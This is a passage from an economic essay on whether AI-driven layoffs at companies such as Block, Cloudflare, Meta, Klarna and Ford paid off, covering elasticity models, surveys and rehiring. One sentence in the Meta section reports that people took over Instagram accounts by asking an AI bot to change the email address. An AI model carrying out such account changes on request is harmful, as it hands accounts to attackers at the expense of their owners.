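Meta and Amazon also laid off recruiters, HR staff and others whose work has little to do with software. Demand for their work is probably less elastic. A company that can screen job applicants at a third of the cost won't want three times as many applicants screened unless it is hiring more people. Bessen, who is optimistic about developers, warns that occupations with less elastic demand might lose many jobs.

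Employment figures for office work are consistent with this. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The article describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimate that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The two organizations attribute the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

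The financial researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that trend growth in output per worker rose from 2.2% to 5.0% a year after 2022 in information, professional services and finance, the industries that use AI most, according to Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*. But output per worker can rise because a company produces more or because it employs fewer people. Wilkins, drawing on a Financial Times article, notes that lower headcount may account for the gain. Hassabis's argument depends on the first explanation, and Basmajian's figures can't show which one is right.

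### If AI does the added work too

Mechanical looms still needed people to run them, so every additional yard of cloth took some additional human work. The history of textiles is a poor guide if AI can produce additional software without people. Even if demand for software then grew a hundredfold, companies could meet it mostly by buying more computing power instead of hiring engineers.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily technology can replace people. It is separate from the price elasticity of demand. In a standard model, a company's output is (½T^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where T is technology, L is labor and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5 to illustrate a job in which people are hard to replace and 5 to illustrate one in which they are easy to replace.

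Suppose technology becomes ten times as good and labor stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output rises by only 82%, and it falls to zero if the workers leave. If the elasticity is 5, output rises about fivefold, and the company could dismiss everyone and keep 83% of that output. The paper concludes that the Jevons paradox creates jobs in an occupation only if customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology can't easily replace the workers. The formula A^(e−1) assumes the second condition, because it treats AI as making engineers faster.

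Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI doesn't replace software engineers, because people will still decide what to build and be accountable for the result. They expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over simpler ones, and they see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex. They also think society can use laws and professional norms to keep people accountable even if AI becomes able to do the whole job.

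This is persuasive for software that handles payments or medical records, where a mistake could be ruinous and somebody has to take the blame, but less so for a company's internal tools. And if one engineer can decide on and check as much software as ten used to build, the company needs ten times as many projects to keep all ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that supervision takes a lot of time. They mention the developer Simon Willison, who has said that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. But agents that make fewer mistakes should need less supervision, and the success rate OpenAI reported for its own research tasks doubled between March and October 2026.

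People might also make much more software without employing engineers. A lawyer who understands contracts could have an agent build a program for reviewing them. Narayanan and Kapoor would bet against this. They recall that people had the same hope for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but that the hard part turned out to be good judgment about software, which learning a language doesn't provide. The comparison is imperfect, because those languages still required precise instructions, while an agent can work from a vague request and ask questions.

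Bessen makes a more limited reply, that people seem necessary "for the near future" to design new products and check that the software does what they intended. He accepts that employment could fall if companies could produce software without any human labor. He therefore agrees with the pessimists that this would end the growth in developers' jobs, and his main disagreement is about how soon it will happen.

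## Did the companies that cut staff gain by it?

Block and Cloudflare have kept growing since they laid off large parts of their staff, so the cuts have done them no obvious harm. Meta has fared worse, with overloaded teams, low morale and valued engineers leaving for competitors. These results don't show whether Hassabis was right to call such cuts a mistake, because a company can gain from a layoff and still miss a bigger gain.

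Suppose a company dismisses 60 engineers and saves $24 million a year, but gives up new projects that would have earned it an extra $50 million. Its accounts will show the savings but not the missed earnings. If Hassabis is right, though, its products should eventually come out late or break more often, and managers should have to rehire. Over several years, the company should also grow more slowly than similar companies that kept their people. Slower growth would be the most convincing sign, but it would take the longest to appear. If a company decided against starting a drug project in 2026, for example, the drug it gave up would not have been ready until the mid-2030s.

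### Gartner's survey

The most widely quoted evidence that companies don't gain by cutting staff comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at companies that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other "autonomous" technology. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce. Reductions were nearly as common among companies that reported a high return on investment from the technology as among those with small gains or losses. Angelo (2026) reported this in Fortune as a lack of correlation between job cuts and higher returns.

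The result counts against the idea that a company has to cut staff to get returns from AI. If that were true, the companies with the best returns would have cut staff much more often than the rest. Gartner went further in its headline, claiming that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns", which the survey can't support.

The executives rated the return on the technology, not the company's profit, and a company might save a great deal on wages while its AI project disappoints. The sample is also small enough that a gap of up to about eight percentage points between the high-return and low-return groups could arise by chance, if the groups were equal in size. Two opposite effects could also cancel out, since companies whose AI worked well may have cut staff because they could, and those whose AI failed may have done so to recover the money.

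The 80% figure covers only large companies that already used the technology, and they may have cut jobs for other reasons. It is therefore compatible with the finding by Yotzov and colleagues that about nine in ten firms saw no effect of AI on their headcount. Gartner's survey also came before the improvement in coding agents that Dorsey and Prince noticed.

Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, said the companies that improved their returns were those that invested in people's skills and roles. That is close to Hassabis's view. But successful companies may simply have more money to spend on training.

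### Block and Cloudflare

Block is the best test so far, because it cut the largest share of its staff and did so more than half a year ago. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reported that the company's adjusted operating income rose to $923 million in the third quarter of 2026, from $480 million a year earlier, and that it raised its forecast for the year. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, took the results as a sign that AI and automation were making up for the lost staff. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) instead credited almost all of the increase to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion.

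A rough calculation supports something in between. Operating income rose by $443 million. Gross profit rose by about $580 million, but losses on loans and other receivables rose by about $240 million, so together these explain about $340 million of the increase. The remaining $100 million or so must have come from lower spending elsewhere, including nearly $80 million less on product development. Lower spending therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the improvement. The layoffs probably saved more than this, since a growing company would normally have increased its spending.

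Block's product development costs fell only 11% from a year earlier, even though the company had dismissed about 40% of its staff. Block may have made most of the cuts in other departments, or spent part of the savings on AI tools and higher pay. Restructuring cost about $495 million, which would take about five quarters to recover at savings of $100 million a quarter.

Within weeks of laying off more than 4,000 people, Block rehired only about four of them, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of those rehired said managers had blamed a clerical error for the dismissal.

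The table compares growth over the previous year at three companies, before and after their main cuts of 2026.

| Company | Share of staff cut | Measure | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | About 40%, February | Gross profit | 24% (fourth quarter of 2025) | 22% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Cloudflare | About 20%, May | Revenue | 34% (first quarter of 2026) | 39% (third quarter of 2026) |
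| Meta | About 10%, May | Revenue | 33% (first quarter of 2026) | 26% (third quarter of 2026) |

The company that cut the least staff slowed the most, but three companies are far too few to establish a pattern. The larger staffs they had before the cuts also produced most of what they sold in the third quarter. Block forecasts gross profit growth of 15% in 2027. If growth slows to that rate, Block may have fewer new products to sell, or it may only be that fast growth is hard to sustain.

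### Meta since May

The Reuters investigation into Meta's plan to shrink teams, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that by the May layoffs, internal data suggested that agents were not bringing the hoped-for productivity gains. According to the figures relayed in Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, code changes rose by 220%, but changes that reached users rose by only 36%.

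To cut a team by 60% without losing output, Meta needed each remaining person to produce two and a half times as much. If changes that reach users are a fair measure of output, a gain of 36% per engineer would allow a cut of about 26%, which is more than the 10% of staff Meta laid off. But Meta also transferred thousands of people to AI work, and The Pragmatic Engineer reports that some teams lost 30% to 40% of their members and struggled with the workload. A team that loses 40% of its members needs each remaining person to produce 67% more to maintain its output.

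Incidents, presumably outages and similar failures, rose by 40%, about as much as the number of changes reaching users did. Each change may have been no riskier than before, but engineers had more failures to fix. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, thinks a team needs at least six engineers to take turns handling urgent faults, but Meta planned "AI-native" teams of three to five.

The most embarrassing failure let people take over Instagram accounts by asking an AI bot to change the email address. The newsletter does not establish that the layoffs were to blame, since a larger staff might also have missed the flaw.

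Morale at Meta fell sharply. The share of staff with a favorable view of the company dropped from 74% to 55%, according to Politis. In June, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that morale was "maybe not the worst" in his 20 years there "but it's probably up there" (BenefitsPRO, 2026). The layoffs weren't the only cause, since at about the same time Meta was also recording employees' keystrokes and moving engineers into jobs they hadn't chosen.

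In The Pragmatic Engineer's August account, Orosz also described a wave of resignations at Meta. He spoke to seven senior engineers who had resigned and been offered extra shares to stay, worth $400,000 to more than $1 million over three years. Meta had not made such offers before. Three of the engineers he knew of had offers from Anthropic, and all three left, one a month after agreeing to stay. A $1 million grant costs Meta about $333,000 a year, most of what it saves by dismissing one employee at its median pay.

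This is the clearest documented cost of the layoffs at Meta, but its size is unknown. Orosz gives no overall resignation rate. He is a strong critic of the company, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to him. Anthropic and OpenAI were also hiring heavily before their share sales and would have tempted some of these engineers anyway. Orosz also found that Meta withdrew the notices of many British employees whose jobs were at risk, but only after they had started looking for other work.

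Orosz credits the forced transfers with restarting Meta's work on AI coding models and with the release of Muse Spark, which one ranking placed seventh in the world at the time. He thinks the harm outweighed these gains. Zuckerberg may disagree, since he regards leading in AI as a matter of survival.

Amazon is harder to judge from outside. It has cut staff so many times since October 2025 that any later success or failure is difficult to connect with a particular round. Its revenue also depends heavily on warehouses and deliveries, which the corporate layoffs did not directly affect.

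### Klarna and Ford

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the usual example of an employer that replaced people with AI and regretted it. It shrank from 3,800 employees to 2,000 and said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting human agents again.

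The popular story leaves out how Klarna shrank and whom it then hired. Siemiatkowski had described the shrinkage as "natural attrition", according to Gizmodo, meaning that Klarna did not replace people who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new agents were freelancers who would log in from home "in an Uber-type of setup", and that he hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna already used. A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from these freelancers, Klarna would still not replace employees who left.

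So Klarna changed its mind about how much customer service a chatbot could handle well, but not about needing a smaller staff. Its results since then have been mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 12%, and the company made an adjusted operating profit and a smaller net loss than a year before. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributed these results to more payments and slower growth in transaction costs. But profit was below expectations, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

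Ford's experience supports Hassabis better. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had relied too much on automated quality checks. Over three years it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 experienced engineers to find faults before parts reached the factory. A vice president, Charles Poon, said Ford had wrongly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). The chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranties and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars.

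If each engineer cost $250,000 a year, all 350 would cost less than $90 million. The money Ford saved by having fewer of them would have been small beside the cost of the faults they could prevent. Ford kept using AI, though, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that it was an important part of the improvement, along with the engineers' expertise. There is no sign that Ford had dismissed these engineers because of AI, so this isn't quite the reversal that headlines suggest.

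### How often companies rehire

Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, acknowledges that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. Companies announce layoffs but have little reason to announce that they regret them. Hiring managers who had filled jobs like the ones they cut told the staffing firm Robert Half that they did so because the work needed human oversight or good relationships with customers. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave Bussewitz the plausible explanation that employees do a lot of useful work outside their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team, and that managers discover this only when the people have gone.

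Some survey figures are very high. SHL, which sells employment tests, reported in October 2026 that 19.1% of American workers in its sample had lost a job to AI and later been asked to return. The online poll covered 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

The American figure can't be right if it means what it appears to mean, because it would amount to about 30 million people. Employers attributed about 197,000 job cuts to AI in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026, by Challenger's count. Even if Challenger counted only one in a hundred, the total would be about 20 million, and not all of those people would have had an offer to come back. Some respondents may have been thinking of a task or a change of role rather than a dismissal. SHL's results may still be a fair guide to what people would want before returning.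 About half would ask for a substantial raise, which would make rehiring expensive.

Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* cites some other studies in which about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted it. Regret is a vague measure, and an executive might regret how a layoff went without wanting the people back.

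Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay. If that happens, many companies will have saved money despite being wrong about AI. The dismissed workers would have good reason to feel cheated, but the layoffs would not have been a business mistake in Hassabis's sense. Salesforce's plan to hire 1,000 graduates also doesn't mean it regrets cutting 4,000 support jobs, because the graduates may do different work.

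### Older research on layoffs

Research on layoffs from before generative AI gives employers little reason to expect an easy gain. Cascio, Young and Morris (1997), in *Financial Consequences of Employment-Change Decisions in Major U.S. Corporations*, followed large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Those that only cut staff did not earn significantly higher returns than their industry average. Companies that also sold or reorganized their plants and other assets did better. A company that rebuilds its work around AI may be more like those that reorganized, but one that cuts staff first and hopes AI can do the work is like those that only cut staff.

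Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, found that companies that had cut staff later had more resignations, though some personnel policies weakened the effect. The people who resign are often those with the best offers elsewhere, as Meta seems to have found.

*Layoffs, Job Insecurity, and Survivors' Work Effort* (Brockner and colleagues, 1992) found that employees who kept their jobs worked harder when they felt moderately insecure than when they felt very safe or very threatened. A single layoff might therefore increase effort, while repeated rounds like Amazon's could reduce it.

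Meta's history is a reason not to read too much into morale. In an internal survey before the last of the 2022 and 2023 layoffs, only 26% of the employees who answered had confidence in the company's leaders, and 43% felt valued, down 15 points from October 2022, according to Digital Planet. Meta later had record revenue and profits, and by 2025 it had hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount. The earlier layoffs may have been pointless, or they may have let Meta replace people it needed less with people it needed more.

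### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies don't choose layoffs at random, so comparing those that cut with those that didn't can make layoffs look better or worse than they are. Companies often cut because their sales are already falling. Such a company will probably do worse than its competitors afterwards, and the layoff will look harmful even if it helped. But if a company cuts after one unusually bad year, its results will tend to recover anyway, and the layoff will seem to have caused the recovery.

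AI also makes it harder to tell whether layoffs helped, because the companies that use it best may be the most willing to cut staff, and may have done well without the layoffs. Cloudflare's growth could be an example.

A fairer study would compare companies whose sales, profits and hiring had followed similar paths before some of them made cuts. That is possible with hundreds of ordinary firms but very hard with Meta, which has no close equivalent. Alphabet also makes most of its money from advertising and was still adding staff in 2025. But if Alphabet does better than Meta over the next few years, the reason might be its search engine, its cloud business or Meta's lawsuits, rather than which company kept more engineers.

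### Why a company might still prefer to cut

Savings on wages are nearly certain, while most new projects fail. Suppose keeping an engineer for a year costs $400,000, and the engineer's project has a one in ten chance of earning $5 million. On average the project brings in $500,000, so Hassabis would keep the engineer. But if a company can afford only five such projects, there is a 59% chance that all of them fail. A cautious manager there could reasonably take the savings.

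If a company can afford 100 projects, there is almost no chance that all of them will fail. It should expect about ten to succeed and can be fairly confident of coming out ahead. The argument from caution is therefore weak for Meta and Amazon, although their managers may feel differently if their careers depend on one or two projects.

A layoff can also benefit a company while leaving people as a whole worse off. Suppose a company dismisses an employee who costs it $400,000 a year and does work worth $300,000. The company gains $100,000 a year. If the employee then takes six months to find a job with the same pay, they lose $200,000. The layoff was right for the company's shareholders, but in the first year the company and the employee are together $100,000 poorer. Severance pay would shift some of the employee's loss back to the company without reducing the combined loss.
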